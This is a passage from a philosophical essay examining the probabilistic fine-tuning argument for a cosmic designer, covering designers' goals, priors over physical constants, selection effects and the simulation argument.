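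Barnes doesn't think the sceptic can refuse so easily. Probability is a tool for dealing with uncertainty, so having no idea what God would do is not by itself a reason to go without one. He also argues that an inscrutable likelihood would be contagious. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory T after evidence E is

P(T | E) = P(E | T) P(T) / [P(E | T) P(T) + P(E | not-T) P(not-T)]

The last term covers every alternative to T. If the likelihood of the evidence is undefined on even one of them, the last term is undefined, and so is the answer. A doctor who suspects measles could then never say how probable it is, because a god with unknown aims might have wanted the patient to have a rash. Barnes says that most scientists would ignore such an alternative, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. But a sceptic who ignored a God who makes life would be treating that God as impossible,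 which scepticism alone can't justify.

A sceptic about designers can still accept the doctor's diagnosis. Suppose that before examining the patient, she gave a probability of one in a thousand to measles with a rash and one in a million to a meddling god. Even if such a god were certain to cause a rash, it would add at most one in a million to the total probability of a rash, so it could change her probability of measles by no more than about a tenth of a per cent. She can therefore ignore the god without calling it impossible. The same reasoning fails for the fine-tuning argument because the probability of life by chance is so small. If that probability is 1 in 10¹³⁶, a designer's unknown contribution, anywhere between zero and one in a million, could be far smaller or far larger.

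### Ten tosses and a demon

An example from the philosopher Tyler Hildebrand shows the effect of the weights. Somebody tosses a coin ten times. A fair coin produces each of the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails with a probability of 1/1,024. The rival hypothesis is that a demon meddled with the coin to get its favourite sequence.

We don't know which sequence of ten tosses the demon wants, so we give each possible sequence the same weight. The demon always gets what it wants, so if it meddled, the probability of any particular sequence is 1/1,024, the same as by chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and we learn nothing about whether the demon meddled, even if the coin lands heads ten times.

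Now suppose we suspect that a demon would favour heads. We put 1 per cent of our credence about which sequence it would want on all heads, and spread the other 99 per cent evenly over all 1,024 sequences, including all heads.

| Result | Probability by chance | Probability if the demon meddled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads | 0.00098 | 0.01097 | 11.2 |
| Any other single sequence | 0.00098 | 0.00097 | 0.99 |

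Ten heads now favour the demon by about 11 to 1, and any other sequence counts slightly against it. Barnes says that the probabilities any theory assigns to the possible results must add up to one, so whatever we add to one sequence we must take from the others. If we had thought the chance of a meddling demon was one in a million, ten heads would raise it to about 11 in a million.

Weighing the goals therefore helps only if we judge some of them likelier than others. How much likelier depends on how improbable the result is by chance. Let *c* be the probability of the result by chance and *s* the extra weight we give to the goal that would produce it, with the rest spread evenly as before. The likelihood ratio is then

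s/c + (1 − s)

With ten tosses, an extra weight of one in a trillion for all heads leaves the ratio at almost exactly 1. But matching Barnes's figure for life would take 452 heads in a row, and the same extra weight then gives a ratio of about 10¹²⁴. So Hawthorne and Isaacs are right that we could know very little about a designer's goals and still have a strong argument. But we need some reason, however slight, to give life more weight than an even spread over settings would.

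### Writing the goal into the hypothesis

Defining a designer as one who wants the observed result does not give design any extra weight. Suppose the ten tosses give a jumble of heads and tails. A demon that wanted exactly this jumble would have produced it for certain, so the result is 1,024 times as probable on that hypothesis as by chance. But there are 1,024 such possible demons, one for each sequence. If none is likelier than the others, each has only 1/1,024 of whatever prior we gave to a meddling demon, which cancels the gain in likelihood. Jason Waller's hypothesis of a designer who wants intelligent life has the same problem.

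Manley points out that when Jones wins a lottery, we don't usually take seriously the hypothesis that somebody rigged the draw for him, even though it predicts his win far better than chance does. Suppose there are a million tickets, one lottery in 10,000 is rigged, and every ticket holder is equally likely to be the beneficiary. The prior probability that someone rigged the draw for Jones is then one in ten billion. His win multiplies the odds by a million, to about 1 in 10,000, the same odds we would have given for rigging before we knew who had won.

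The conclusion changes if Jones is the organiser's brother-in-law. Suppose half of rigged draws are rigged for a relative of the organiser, and Jones is the only relative with a ticket. The prior probability that the draw was rigged for him is then 1 in 20,000, and after he wins, a draw rigged for him is about 50 times more probable than a fair one. The hypothesis and the evidence are the same as before, but we now know something about the motives of people who rig lotteries.

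A designer's goals can be complicated enough to give the design hypothesis a low prior, however simple the designer itself is. William Lane Craig argues that a divine mind is startlingly simple because a mind without a body has no parts, and this simplicity might be thought to raise the prior. Manley replies with another demon, one that feeds you all your experiences because it wants you to have exactly those. Even if you stipulate that this demon has no parts, the hypothesis is still extravagant, because all the complexity of the world reappears in the demon's wishes.

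The physicist Sean Carroll argues that the early universe was much more orderly than life required, so a designer who wanted only life had no reason to make it that orderly. Defenders of design might therefore want to give the designer a more complicated goal. Barnes suggests that the extra order might have had a purpose, since our view of the night sky depends on low entropy (a high degree of order) across the whole observable universe and not only in our solar system. Carroll regards reasons like this as ad hoc. Barnes's better answer is that if the extra order is just as unexpected without a designer, it favors neither hypothesis. Anyone who wants it to count in favor of design has to add the night sky to the designer's goal and accept a lower prior for that goal.

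### Could life be a likelier goal than the others?

Michael Rota and Philip Goff think that life is more probable with a designer than without one, because life is objectively valuable. *Did the universe design itself?* (Goff 2018) gives the clearest version of the argument. Life has to stand out from the other possibilities, as the poker dealer's royal flushes did, and not only to us. Your existence depended on every pair of your great-great-grandparents meeting, and it matters enormously to you, yet nobody thinks it calls for a special explanation. If the value of life were subjective in the same way, Goff says, a cosmic designer might happen to like life but might equally like random chaos. Life would then be no more probable with a designer than without one, as with the demon that has no favourite.

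Value can make the weights uneven only if the designer responds to it. Goff grants that an agent of the kind Hume described, which acts in the end on desires it didn't adopt for any reason, could want anything, and that such a designer would be as likely to be evil as good. He therefore has a different kind of agent in mind, one that acts because it recognises what it has reason to do. (His candidate isn't God. He proposes that the universe itself is conscious and chose its own constants in the first 10⁻⁴³ seconds.)

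Even this kind of agent might be bad at recognising reasons, or have irrational desires as well. Goff rules out these possibilities by appealing to simplicity, an argument he takes from Swinburne. Scientists prefer zero or infinity to a particular number in between when both fit the data. For instance, they assumed that light had an infinite speed until observations showed otherwise. A flawless ability to respond to reasons is likewise simpler than an ability with a particular flaw. Light is a slightly awkward example because the simple assumption was wrong, but Goff only needs simplicity to make a flawless agent somewhat more probable before the evidence is considered.

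A bigger worry is that Goff has come close to building the goal into his hypothesis. "An agent that responds to objective value made the universe" is a narrower claim than "an agent made the universe", and its prior must cover both the existence of objective value and an agent that acts on it. Goff says that anyone who thinks fine-tuning needs explaining has already accepted that life has objective value. This deals with the existence of objective value, but someone could accept that life is valuable and still doubt that a cosmic designer would care.

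Donahue shows that this may matter little. Suppose you think there is only one chance in a billion that anything is objectively valuable, and only one in a billion that a designer would make life even if something is. The probability that a designer would make life is then one in 10¹⁸, which is still 10¹¹⁸ times the probability of life arising by chance. If you also gave only one chance in a billion that the designer responds to value, it would still be 10¹⁰⁹ times as high.

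The arithmetic is right, but passing such an easy test doesn't show much. Goff mentions the challenge of explaining why fine-tuning doesn't support a God with a fetish for tungsten. Even a prior of 1 in 10³⁰ for such a God, a trillion times lower than 1 in 10¹⁸, is still far above 1 in 10¹³⁶. Explanations without a designer can also pass the test, such as the idea that there are a vast number of universes with different constants, so that life was bound to appear in some of them. Manley points out that to compare this idea with God, we need priors for both, and learning that God does better than chance doesn't supply them. A 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of making life is far higher than 1 in 10¹³⁶, but it is a severe disadvantage against a rival explanation that makes life nearly certain.

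Simplicity could also apply directly to the goals. Some people give more weight to goals with shorter descriptions when they consider which goals a neural network might learn. If we do the same here, and halve a goal's probability for each extra bit, any goal that takes fewer than 452 bits to describe gets more weight than the chance figure, since 10¹³⁶ is about 2⁴⁵². In ordinary computer text, 452 bits are enough for 56 characters, and "make a universe in which living things can exist" takes only 48.

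That argument would succeed very easily, but it depends on describing the designer's goals in English. "Living things" is a short phrase because we already know what it refers to. A description in terms of particles and forces would be far longer, and nobody knows whether 452 bits would be enough. Donahue considers length of description and finds, correctly, that it gives life no advantage over black holes or three electrons. In the language of physics, three electrons would probably get more weight than life. But the argument only requires that life get more weight than it would from an even spread over all the settings. The doubtful assumption is that a designer is more likely to have goals that are short to describe. Preferring simple theories has worked well in science, but we have no experience with designers of universes that would tell us whether they prefer simple goals.

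### Using a range instead of a number

So far each weight has been a single number. On the classical Bayesian view, you have an exact credence in every proposition you can think of, including that it will snow in London next New Year's Day. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, and allow your credence to be a range, such as 5 to 20 per cent. You can picture the range as the spread of answers from a committee whose members each have an exact credence and update it by Bayes' rule.

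Donahue accepts ranges and thinks they give the best account of what the sceptic means. If you have no evidence about a proposition, your credence should be the whole range between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints. On this view, the sceptic still does the calculation. Suppose every member of the committee starts with even odds on a designer and accepts the figure of 1 in 10¹³⁶ for chance, but their values for P(L | D) cover everything between 0 and 1. After learning that the universe permits life, some members think a designer is almost certain and others think it is almost impossible, so the committee as a whole has no view.

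A lower bound on the range would change this completely. If no member puts P(L | D) below one in a billion, every member ends up with odds of at least 10¹²⁷ to 1 in favour of a designer. The offer of one in a billion is better understood as such a bound, because the defender then only has to know that the true figure isn't lower. Manson can still ask what justifies the bound, and saying that it is very low doesn't answer him.

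Sometimes we can tell which way the evidence points without a floor. In the ten-toss example, suppose the committee has no idea how much weight to give to a demon that wants all heads, so its members' values cover the whole range from 0 to 1. They agree to spread the remaining weight evenly over all 1,024 sequences. Each member then finds that ten heads favour the demon by some factor between 1 and 1,024. They can't say how strong the evidence is, but they agree that it doesn't count against the demon. They agree only because none of them believes in a demon that particularly dislikes heads. A sceptic about fine-tuning doesn't have to make the corresponding assumption, since Barnes's own list of possibilities includes a God who wants to avoid making physical life.

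People who start with the full range can never learn anything. Suppose the committee already knows that a demon is responsible, and wants to know whether it always wants heads or picks a new favourite at random each time. The members' credences that it always wants heads cover everything between 0 and 1. Ten heads multiply each member's odds by 1,024, but a member who started at one in 100,000 has only reached about 1 per cent, and others started lower still. The range stays the same however many heads come up.

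Suppose a sceptic allows the full range of probabilities that God would want to write to us. He would be in the same position if the stars spelled out the Nicene Creed. To learn from the stars, he must rule out some of the extreme values before he looks up. Boyce's appeal to human history gives him a reason to do so. But then he has accepted that even weak evidence about a designer's aims can set a minimum probability, and he has to explain why nothing we know about the value of life could set one too.

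## How can designed and undesigned outcomes be compared?

The poker dealer's three royal flushes suggest cheating and your own three worthless hands don't, although an honest deal is just as unlikely to produce those exact cards in either case. Every particular sequence of three hands is that improbable, and every three deals produce one, so improbability alone can't show that someone cheated.

The royal flushes were about 18 trillion times more probable from a cheat than from an honest dealer. But a cheat also has a reason to give *you* bad hands. Suppose he only gives you hands with nothing better than a high card. An honest dealer gives you such a hand about half the time, and three in a row about one time in eight. Your exact hands are therefore about eight times as probable from this cheat as from an honest dealer, which is a slight reason for suspicion. The ratio is far smaller than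 18 trillion because the cheat has no reason to choose these bad hands over all the others.

A striking pattern isn't enough to show design. In October 2022 a lottery in the Philippines drew 9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54, and people called for an investigation. There are about 29 million possible draws, all equally probable if the lottery is fair. Somebody who rigs a lottery wants to be the only winner, and many other people are likely to have picked the multiples of nine, so a thief would probably have chosen numbers that look random.

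### Specified complexity

The mathematician William Dembski, a leading advocate of "intelligent design", tried to turn the difference between royal flushes and worthless hands into a test. He argued that an event shows design if it has specified complexity, meaning that it is both improbable ("complex") and fits a pattern we could have described without seeing it ("specified"). For questions on the scale of the whole universe, he set the threshold at 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. This is extremely cautious, since a dealer could give himself 25 royal flushes in a row without reaching it.

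But the test uses only the probability of the event without a designer. It reaches design by ruling out natural law and chance. Because it leaves out how probable the pattern would be with a designer, it can't distinguish a pattern that a designer would want from one that is merely easy to describe.

People often recognise a specified pattern because they know who would want it. In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, Fumagalli (2025) imagines a monkey that types the first canto of Dante's *Inferno*, 5,020 letters long, without a mistake. Any other string of that length is just as improbable, but we would suspect a trick because plenty of people know the poem and could have arranged it. Someone who had never heard of Dante or Italian might see nothing odd in the text.

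### Counting bits of optimisation

In October 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a measure that makes the designer's preferences explicit. List the possible outcomes in order of preference, and find the probability of getting one at least as good as the actual outcome if nobody is steering. Then

optimisation in bits = log₂(1 / probability of an outcome at least as good)

If only one outcome in 1,024 is as good as the actual one, the measure is 10 bits, and each further halving of that share adds one bit. Here is the measure for a single hand of poker:

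| Hand | What the dealer wants | Deck | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal flush | The highest hand | All 52 cards | 19.3 |
| Royal flush | The highest hand | Only tens and above | 11.9 |
| Royal flush | The lowest hand | All 52 cards | 0 |
| Any worthless hand | Exactly that hand | All 52 cards | 21.3 |

The royal flush's score falls from 19.3 bits to zero if the dealer wants to lose, and to 11.9 bits if someone removed the low cards from the deck. The measure therefore depends on an order of preference and an undesigned distribution, both of which must be specified separately.

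The last row shows what happens if we choose the dealer's preferences after seeing the hand. A dealer who wanted exactly this worthless hand has done better than one who wanted a good hand and got a royal flush. But he might have wanted any of about 2.6 million hands, so the low prior probability that he wanted this one cancels the 21.3 bits, as with the demon and the coin.

### Probability over an endless range

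We can calculate the undesigned distribution for poker because we know what is in the deck. People have misjudged it in nature. Isaac Newton thought that the orderly motion of the planets required a designer, and in 1734 Daniel Bernoulli worked out how improbable one part of that order was. The orbits of the six known planets lay within about seven degrees of one another, a thirteenth of a right angle. Treating the orbits as independent, he put the chance at 1 in 13⁵, or about 1 in 371,000. But the orbits weren't independent. The planets formed from a single rotating disc, so they were likely to end up in nearly the same plane. (Bernoulli himself inferred a physical cause rather than a designer.)

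The constants of physics are harder still, because some of them might have been any number at all, and we can't treat all those values as equally probable. The number line contains infinitely many stretches of length one, and they can't all have the same probability, just as infinitely many goals can't. The probabilities have to add up to one, but the total would be infinite if each were above zero and zero if each were zero.

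Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup raised this problem in 2001. *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* (Colyvan, Garfield and Priest, 2005) adds that if we compare lengths anyway, the range that permits life has probability zero, because it is a finite piece of an infinite line. The fine-tuning argument would then show that life was impossible without a designer, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. A range billions of times wider would also have probability zero, so the argument would work just as well for a universe that hardly needed tuning.

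Fumagalli mentions that the division by zero can be avoided with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. But the much wider range would get an infinitesimal probability too, so even very coarse tuning would still look like overwhelming evidence.

The other solution is to limit the range of values. The philosopher John Leslie compares the argument to a case where a bullet hits a lone fly on a large bare stretch of wall. We would suspect a marksman even if flies covered the rest of the wall, because only the area around the lone fly matters. Colyvan and colleagues reply that someone has to decide how large the range is. The probability of life is zero if the range includes every number, and 1 if it includes only values consistent with physics as we find it, including its constants. Anyone who wants a small probability above zero must carefully choose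 a range in between.

### Where 1 in 10¹³⁶ comes from

Barnes thinks physics provides the limits. A constant such as the mass of a particle has meaning only within a theory, and our theories stop working at the Planck mass, about a fiftieth of a milligram. A single particle that heavy would be its own black hole, and nobody has a theory that covers both quantum effects and gravity that strong. So he spreads the probability of such a constant evenly between zero and the Planck limit (or, for the cosmological constant, between a negative and a positive limit).

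Constants without units have no such general limit. Barnes follows physicists in expecting them to be near 1. He gives half the probability to values below 1 and half to values above it, with less for values further from 1.

He then calculates an upper limit for each group of constants:

| Constants | What happens outside the range that permits life | Probability of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | One second after the Big Bang, the universe collapses or structures stop forming | 1 in 10⁹⁰ |
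| Higgs field value, which sets the scale of particle masses | Hydrogen is unstable, or no nuclei hold together | 1 in 10³³ |
| Numbers that set the masses of the electron and two quarks | There are no stable atoms or stars | 1 in 10¹³ |

The last figure is the product of three upper limits, 3 × 10⁻⁵, 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the three rows gives 1 in 10¹³⁶. The figure for the cosmological constant errs in favour of chance, because it counts any universe that lasts more than a second.

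The probability depends on which constants the calculation includes. Without the pure numbers, it is 1 in 10¹²³. With them included, adding the masses of neutrinos, which are very light particles, would contribute a factor of 10³³ and make it 1 in 10¹⁶⁹. Barnes leaves those masses out, partly because life could also exist if neutrinos had no mass. He also leaves out the orderly state of the early universe. The physicist Roger Penrose put the probability of that state at 1 in 10 to the power 10¹²³, which is so small that it would make the other numbers here irrelevant. If we follow Sinhababu and also vary the laws that connect matter to minds, the figure no longer holds, because under some of those laws minds could exist whatever the constants were.

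The result also depends on how one spreads the probability. Barnes spreads it evenly over the square of the Higgs value, because quantum corrections affect the square. Spreading it evenly over the value itself would turn the 10³³ into about 10^16.5, and the total into about 1 in 10^119.5. Giving every power of ten the same probability would change the result much more. If the square could be anything from 10⁻⁶⁰ of the Planck limit up to the limit itself, the range that permits life would cover 1.2 of the 60 powers of ten, for a probability of about 1 in 50. Barnes objects, with good reason, that zero is an allowed value and there are infinitely many powers of ten between zero and the limit, so the lower cut-off is arbitrary, and without it the probabilities can't add up to 1.

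He also argues that physicists need distributions like his for ordinary work. To test a theory with an unknown constant, they average its predictions over the values the constant might have, so rejecting all such distributions would make the theory untestable. This is a fair reply to the objection that these distributions make no sense. But when physicists measure a constant, good data usually make the starting distribution matter little. The fine-tuning argument has no data to correct the starting distribution, so its answer can be no more reliable than the choice of distribution.

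Colyvan and colleagues raise a related objection, that our universe gives us at least as much reason to believe in an undesigned distribution concentrated on life-permitting values as in a designer. This reply has the same weakness as defining the designer as one who wants life. A distribution could be concentrated anywhere, and if we have no reason to expect one place over another, the low prior probability that it is concentrated on life-permitting values cancels the gain in likelihood.

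For some constants there is such a reason. Barnes makes no estimate for the curvature of space, because there are theoretical reasons to expect it to be zero, and zero permits life. A cosmological constant of zero would permit life too. Suppose we give a one-in-a-million chance that some unknown principle keeps it close to zero without a designer. The 1 in 10⁹⁰ then becomes about one in a million, and this very modest doubt raises the total by a factor of 10⁸⁴, to a still tiny 1 in 10⁵².

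Barnes says that unknown laws might require more fine-tuning as easily as less, and that the two possibilities cancel out. They don't, because we have to average the probabilities themselves. If the true figure were equally likely to be 1 in 10³⁰⁰ or 1 in 10, the average would be about 1 in 20. His stronger argument is that physicists have tried many alternative laws on paper and found none that permits life without fine-tuning.

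### Strict laws and lax laws

Boyce treated the existence of life as already known and the strictness of its requirements as the new evidence. Others describe this in terms of laws. They call laws strict if life is possible with only a tiny share of the constants and initial conditions that could go with them, and lax if it is possible with most. Given that life exists, finding that our laws are strict favours a designer only if strict laws are more probable with a designer than without one. Boyce simply assumed that a God who intended life would be as likely to choose strict laws as lax ones, but philosophers disagree about this.

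Suppose there are just two possible sets of laws, strict and lax, each with 100 possible settings. One setting permits life under the strict laws, and 99 do under the lax laws. If nobody designed the universe and all 200 combinations are equally likely, the probability that the laws are strict, given that life exists, is 1 per cent.

Now suppose there is a designer and we know only that it wants life. Jonathan Weisberg says we can't guess which of the 100 life-permitting worlds it would choose, so each gets the same probability. Strict laws have a probability of 1 per cent with or without a designer, so finding that the laws are strict favours neither side. Roger White thinks a designer can pick either set of laws and then choose a setting that permits life. We have no reason to think it would prefer lax laws, so strict ones have a probability of 50 per cent, and finding them favours a designer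 by 50 to 1. In *What fine-tuning's got to do with it* (2011), White argues that the assumptions Weisberg grants are enough to make fine-tuning relevant.

Some defenders of the argument prefer to consider life and fine-tuning together. Bradley (2012), in *Weisberg on Design*, argues that life supports design, but only given fine-tuning. Barnes similarly says that we should calculate the probability of all the evidence, whatever order we learned it in, and that the probability of life by chance is then tiny again. But his calculation assumes, as White does, that our laws are equally probable with and without a designer. On Weisberg's assumption, life and strict laws together have a probability of 1 in 100 with a designer and 1 in 200 without one. This evidence favors a designer by a factor of only 2, the same as if we had learned nothing about the laws.

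Dorst and Dorst, in *Splitting the (In)Difference*, argue that nobody needs to settle this dispute, because we should give some credence to both White's idea and Weisberg's. They see the appeal of Weisberg's idea and also find White's natural. To explain White's, they compare the designer to a novelist who wants the hero to overcome a challenge. The novelist controls the whole story, so we have no reason to expect an easy challenge.

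To work out the consequences, they picture every possible world as a point in a square with sides of length 1. The laws become less strict from left to right, and each vertical line contains all the settings for laws of equal strictness. At a distance *x* from the left edge, a share *x* of the settings permit life. The life-permitting worlds therefore fill a triangle with an area of one half.

Let S be the claim that our laws lie in a narrow strip of width ε where only 1 setting in 10⁵³ permits life, an estimate taken from the philosopher Robin Collins. L, D and N stand as before for life, a designer and no designer. If there is no designer, every world in the triangle is equally probable, so P(S | L & N) is the strip's share of the triangle's area:

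P(S | L & N) = (10⁻⁵³ × ε) / ½ = 2 × 10⁻⁵³ × ε

Weisberg's assumption gives the same figure with a designer. On White's, every degree of strictness is equally probable, so the figure is the strip's share of the width, which is ε. If your credence in White's assumption is *w*, then whatever else you believe,

P(S | L & D) ≥ w × ε

Strict laws therefore favour a designer if *w* is greater than 2 in 10⁵³. To avoid this conclusion, you would have to be as sure that White's assumption is wrong as you are that a fair coin won't land heads 175 times in a row. If you give the assumption a one-in-a-million chance of being right, strict laws are at least 5 × 10⁴⁶ times as probable with a designer as without one.

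According to Dorst and Dorst, how much credence White's view deserves depends partly on what laws of nature are. If laws govern events, a designer might choose the laws first and the constants afterwards, as White imagines. If laws only summarise events, it is more natural to imagine the designer choosing a whole world at once, as Weisberg does.

### How sure is the undesigned side?

The calculation assumes that the designer is certain to make life. Dorst and Dorst acknowledge this, and ask readers to take "designer" to mean one who is intent on making life. As with Waller's hypothesis, this gives the designer a lower prior. Suppose instead that a designer wants life with probability *q*, and otherwise prevents it. Life and strict laws together are then at least *q* × *w* × 10⁵³ times as probable with a designer as without one. If *q* and *w* are each one in a billion, that is still a factor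 of 10³⁵. But the calculation won't persuade someone who thinks a designer's goals are inscrutable, because without a lower limit on *q* there is none on the product.

A less obvious assumption is that, without a designer, all the life-permitting worlds are equally probable. Dorst and Dorst say we can be "sure (or sure enough)" of this, and they show that their argument still works if the probabilities are only roughly equal. But the argument depends on taking even the slightest doubt about Weisberg's assumption seriously, so they should take doubts about this one seriously too.

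One such doubt is that strict laws may be much more common than lax ones, so that laws ten times as strict are ten times as common. Their greater number would make up for the smaller share of settings that permit life. Given that life exists, every degree of strictness would then be equally probable without a designer, just as White thinks it is with one. No one has found any laws that permit life without fine-tuning, which gives this idea some support.

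Suppose that, given life and no designer, you put one chance in a million on this idea, and one chance in two on White's assumption. Strict laws then favour a designer by about 500,000 to 1. The factor would have been more than 10⁵² if you had no doubts about the undesigned side. If you find the two ideas equally plausible, strict laws favour neither side. So Dorst and Dorst have shown that a small credence in White's assumption can matter a great deal, but only for someone who is much surer of how undesigned worlds would turn out than of how designed ones would.

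### The firing squad

Elliott Sober objects to using life as evidence at all, because we would not exist to observe a universe that doesn't permit life. Given that we exist, the probability that we observe a life-permitting universe is 1 with or without a designer, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The physicist Arthur Eddington gave a simple example of this kind of selection effect. A fisherman finds that every fish in his net is longer than a certain length, but the holes in the net let anything shorter escape. His catch would have looked the same however many small fish were in the lake, so he can't learn from it whether there are any.

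In *Anthropic Observation Selection Effects and the Design Argument*, Schnall (2009) says that many people find Sober's objection puzzling or easy to refute, but thinks it is partly right and partly wrong. The best-known reply is Leslie's story of a firing squad, in which twelve marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. If each would miss by accident one time in a hundred, the chance of twelve accidental misses is 1 in 10²⁴. Even if the prisoner had thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that the marksmen would agree to spare him, he should now be almost certain that they did. But by Sober's reasoning, he should learn nothing from his survival, because he could not have observed his own death.

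The prisoner's situation differs from the fisherman's. The fisherman gets a catch whether or not there are small fish, and the net only affects what he catches. The prisoner will almost certainly be alive to observe something if the marksmen meant to miss, and almost certainly won't be if they meant to hit him. If he took his survival for granted, he would ignore the evidence about which they intended.

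Unlike us, the prisoner existed before the event in question, so he could have worked out in advance what his survival would mean. Nobody existed before the universe to do the same. I doubt this matters. Suppose the prisoner has a daughter, conceived a year after the marksmen missed. She would never have existed if they had hit him, and she could not have reasoned about the outcome in advance. If she later learns about the firing squad, she should still conclude that they missed on purpose.

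Sober's objection also doesn't apply to the discovery that our laws are strict. Our existence guarantees that the constants permit life, but not that few other values would. Physicists could have existed and found that almost any values permit life. Fumagalli reports that Sober accepted this in 2019. Someone who still rejects the firing-squad reply therefore can't use Barnes's figure for the probability of life by chance, but has to decide whether strict laws are any more likely given a designer who wanted life than given chance.

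## What would the makers of a simulated world want?

A designer of our universe could be a god, but it could also be a civilisation that runs our world as a computer program. In 2003, Nick Bostrom gave an argument for taking this second possibility seriously, and the strength of that argument depends partly on what such civilisations would want.

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) restates his argument that at least one of three things is true: humans are very likely to die out before they can run simulations containing conscious people, civilisations that can run them almost never run many simulations of their own past (ancestor simulations), or we almost certainly live in a simulation. If many civilisations ran many ancestor simulations, most people with experiences like ours would be inside one. They couldn't tell that they were, so we should then conclude that we are probably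 among them.

The makers' motives matter to the second possibility. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's numerical version of the argument. Suppose one in ten original populations (those outside any simulation) eventually creates a thousand simulated populations of its own size. Simulated people then outnumber originals by a hundred to one, and the probability that we are simulated is about 99 per cent. But if one in ten could run the simulations and only one in a thousand of those wanted to, there would be one simulated person for every ten originals, and the probability would be 9 per cent.

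The makers of a simulated world wouldn't need a strong motive if running it took little of their computing power. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power, and a civilisation could have many such computers.

### Makers who resemble us

The makers of an ancestor simulation would descend from people much like the ones inside it, so our interests are some evidence of theirs. Hume's complaint that we have nothing to compare God with therefore applies less to them. People already run simulations for research, planning and entertainment, and it wouldn't be surprising if their descendants did too.

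Unlike an omnipotent God, the makers would also have limited computing power, so they would have a reason to conserve it, whatever the simulation is for. Bostrom expects them to leave out details that nobody is looking at, as video games do.

But he accepts that the makers might simulate people very unlike their own ancestors. He doesn't see how to estimate the probability that the makers resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives. That is circular if we wanted to infer their motives from the resemblance. Even our own descendants might have changed a great deal by the time they could build such computers.

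### Is our evidence about their world worth anything?

We use the physics we have measured to estimate what future computers could do. If we live in a simulation, we have measured the physics of a program, and the physics of the makers' world may be quite different. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objected in 2013 that the simulation argument depends on selective scepticism, because its defenders trust our evidence about computing power and then conclude that we probably live in a simulation, where we can't trust that evidence.

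Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, the makers' world permits simulations and the third possibility is true. If we aren't, he argues, our evidence about computing is reliable and the original reasoning applies. This may save the three-way claim, but it tells us very little about the makers. If we are in a simulation, we learn only that they could run one and did.

In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) tries to avoid Birch's problem while arguing for a stronger conclusion, that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. He asks how many simulated people we should expect for each original *if we are originals ourselves*, rather than assuming that simulated people really outnumber originals. In that case our evidence is about the real world, so we can use it.

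In his example, an original person should give a 90 per cent chance that nobody like us ever gets simulated, and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 simulated people for every original. The expected number is therefore 10. We can now compare three possibilities:

| Possibility | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| We are originals and there are no simulated people | 9 |
| We are originals and there are 100 simulated people for each original | 1 |
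| We are simulated, in a world with that same ratio | 100 |

The last weight is 100 because, in a world with 100 simulated people for each original, we are 100 times as likely to be simulated as to be original. The odds that we are simulated are then 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, which matches the expected number of simulated people per original. Thomas proves that the odds are always at least as high as this expected number if we have no other relevant evidence. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a billion simulated people for each original would give odds of 1,000 to 1.

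We may have other evidence, though. The universe seems to be vast, billions of years old and mostly lifeless, and makers trying to save resources would only make it look that way. If we know that it really is vast and mostly lifeless, this counts in favour of our being originals, but not if we know only how it looks. Thomas leans towards the view that we know only how it looks, but admits that he has no compelling argument for it.

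He also rejects the common idea that finding a laboratory running huge numbers of simulations would give us more reason to think we were simulated. Suppose the original world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of those runs 100 more, and the process stops there. About 99 per cent of all the worlds contain no simulations, so finding simulations in ours could be evidence that we are in the original.

*Simulation expectation* (Thomas 2021) gave an earlier version of the argument, and Joe Carlsmith objected that it applies the lesson of the simulation argument at one step but not at the next. In the example, Thomas keeps the 9 to 1 ratio between the first two rows and adds an enormous third row. But someone who was initially 90 per cent sure that there would be no simulations could keep that figure and divide the other 10 per cent between the last two rows in the ratio of 1 to 100. The probability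 of being simulated would then be 9.9 per cent. The drawback is that, if we are originals, the chance that our descendants will run simulations drops from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, although we have learned nothing new about them. Carlsmith admits that this is presumptuous too, but finds it less so than near-certainty that we are simulated.

### Two kinds of simulation argument

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of arguing that we might be simulated. In one, we start with our ordinary picture of the world, add the simulations that our descendants will run, and realise that we can't tell which of the people in the picture we are. He thinks this fails because we usually can tell. He can see the particular books on his shelf, and the simulated people won't see exactly the same ones. For a clearer case, he imagines a world government that allows only simulations of squid-people with tentacles,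 where a human could easily tell that he wasn't one of them.

The other kind of argument concerns which pictures we should have considered in the first place. Suppose a world contains one original 21st century and nine realistic simulations of it, and Carlsmith's bookshelf appears in just one of the ten. Before looking at any evidence, we have no reason to expect the shelf in the original rather than in any particular simulation. That gives ten equally probable pictures, and Carlsmith's books fit all of them. So if the world is like this, the probability that he is in the original is only 10 per cent.

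This second argument also works for the squid. If humans might simulate squid-people, some other species might just as well be simulating humans who plan to simulate squid-people. Carlsmith thinks this is the better kind of argument, although it depends on judging which worlds are similar enough to deserve similar probabilities. But it makes the makers harder to predict, because they could be almost anybody, whereas the first kind starts from *our* descendants, whose interests we can guess at.

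### The makers' own physics

In *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Mizrahi proposes that our living in a simulation could explain why the constants of physics permit life. If so, this fine-tuning might be evidence of a designer who need not be supernatural or have immense power and knowledge.

Donahue replies with a dilemma. If the makers' world has the same physics as ours, it is fine-tuned too, and its fine-tuning is still unexplained. If their physics is different and doesn't need fine-tuning, we have no basis for inferring their preferences from ours. They might not even have evolved by natural selection.

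Donahue adds that makers whose physics is alien to ours would probably copy that physics into their simulations, since they already know it can support observers. This is a guess about their instrumental goals, so it doesn't require knowing what they ultimately want. But it isn't obviously right, because game designers often use much simpler physics than ours to reduce computation, and Bostrom expects the makers of a simulation to take shortcuts too.

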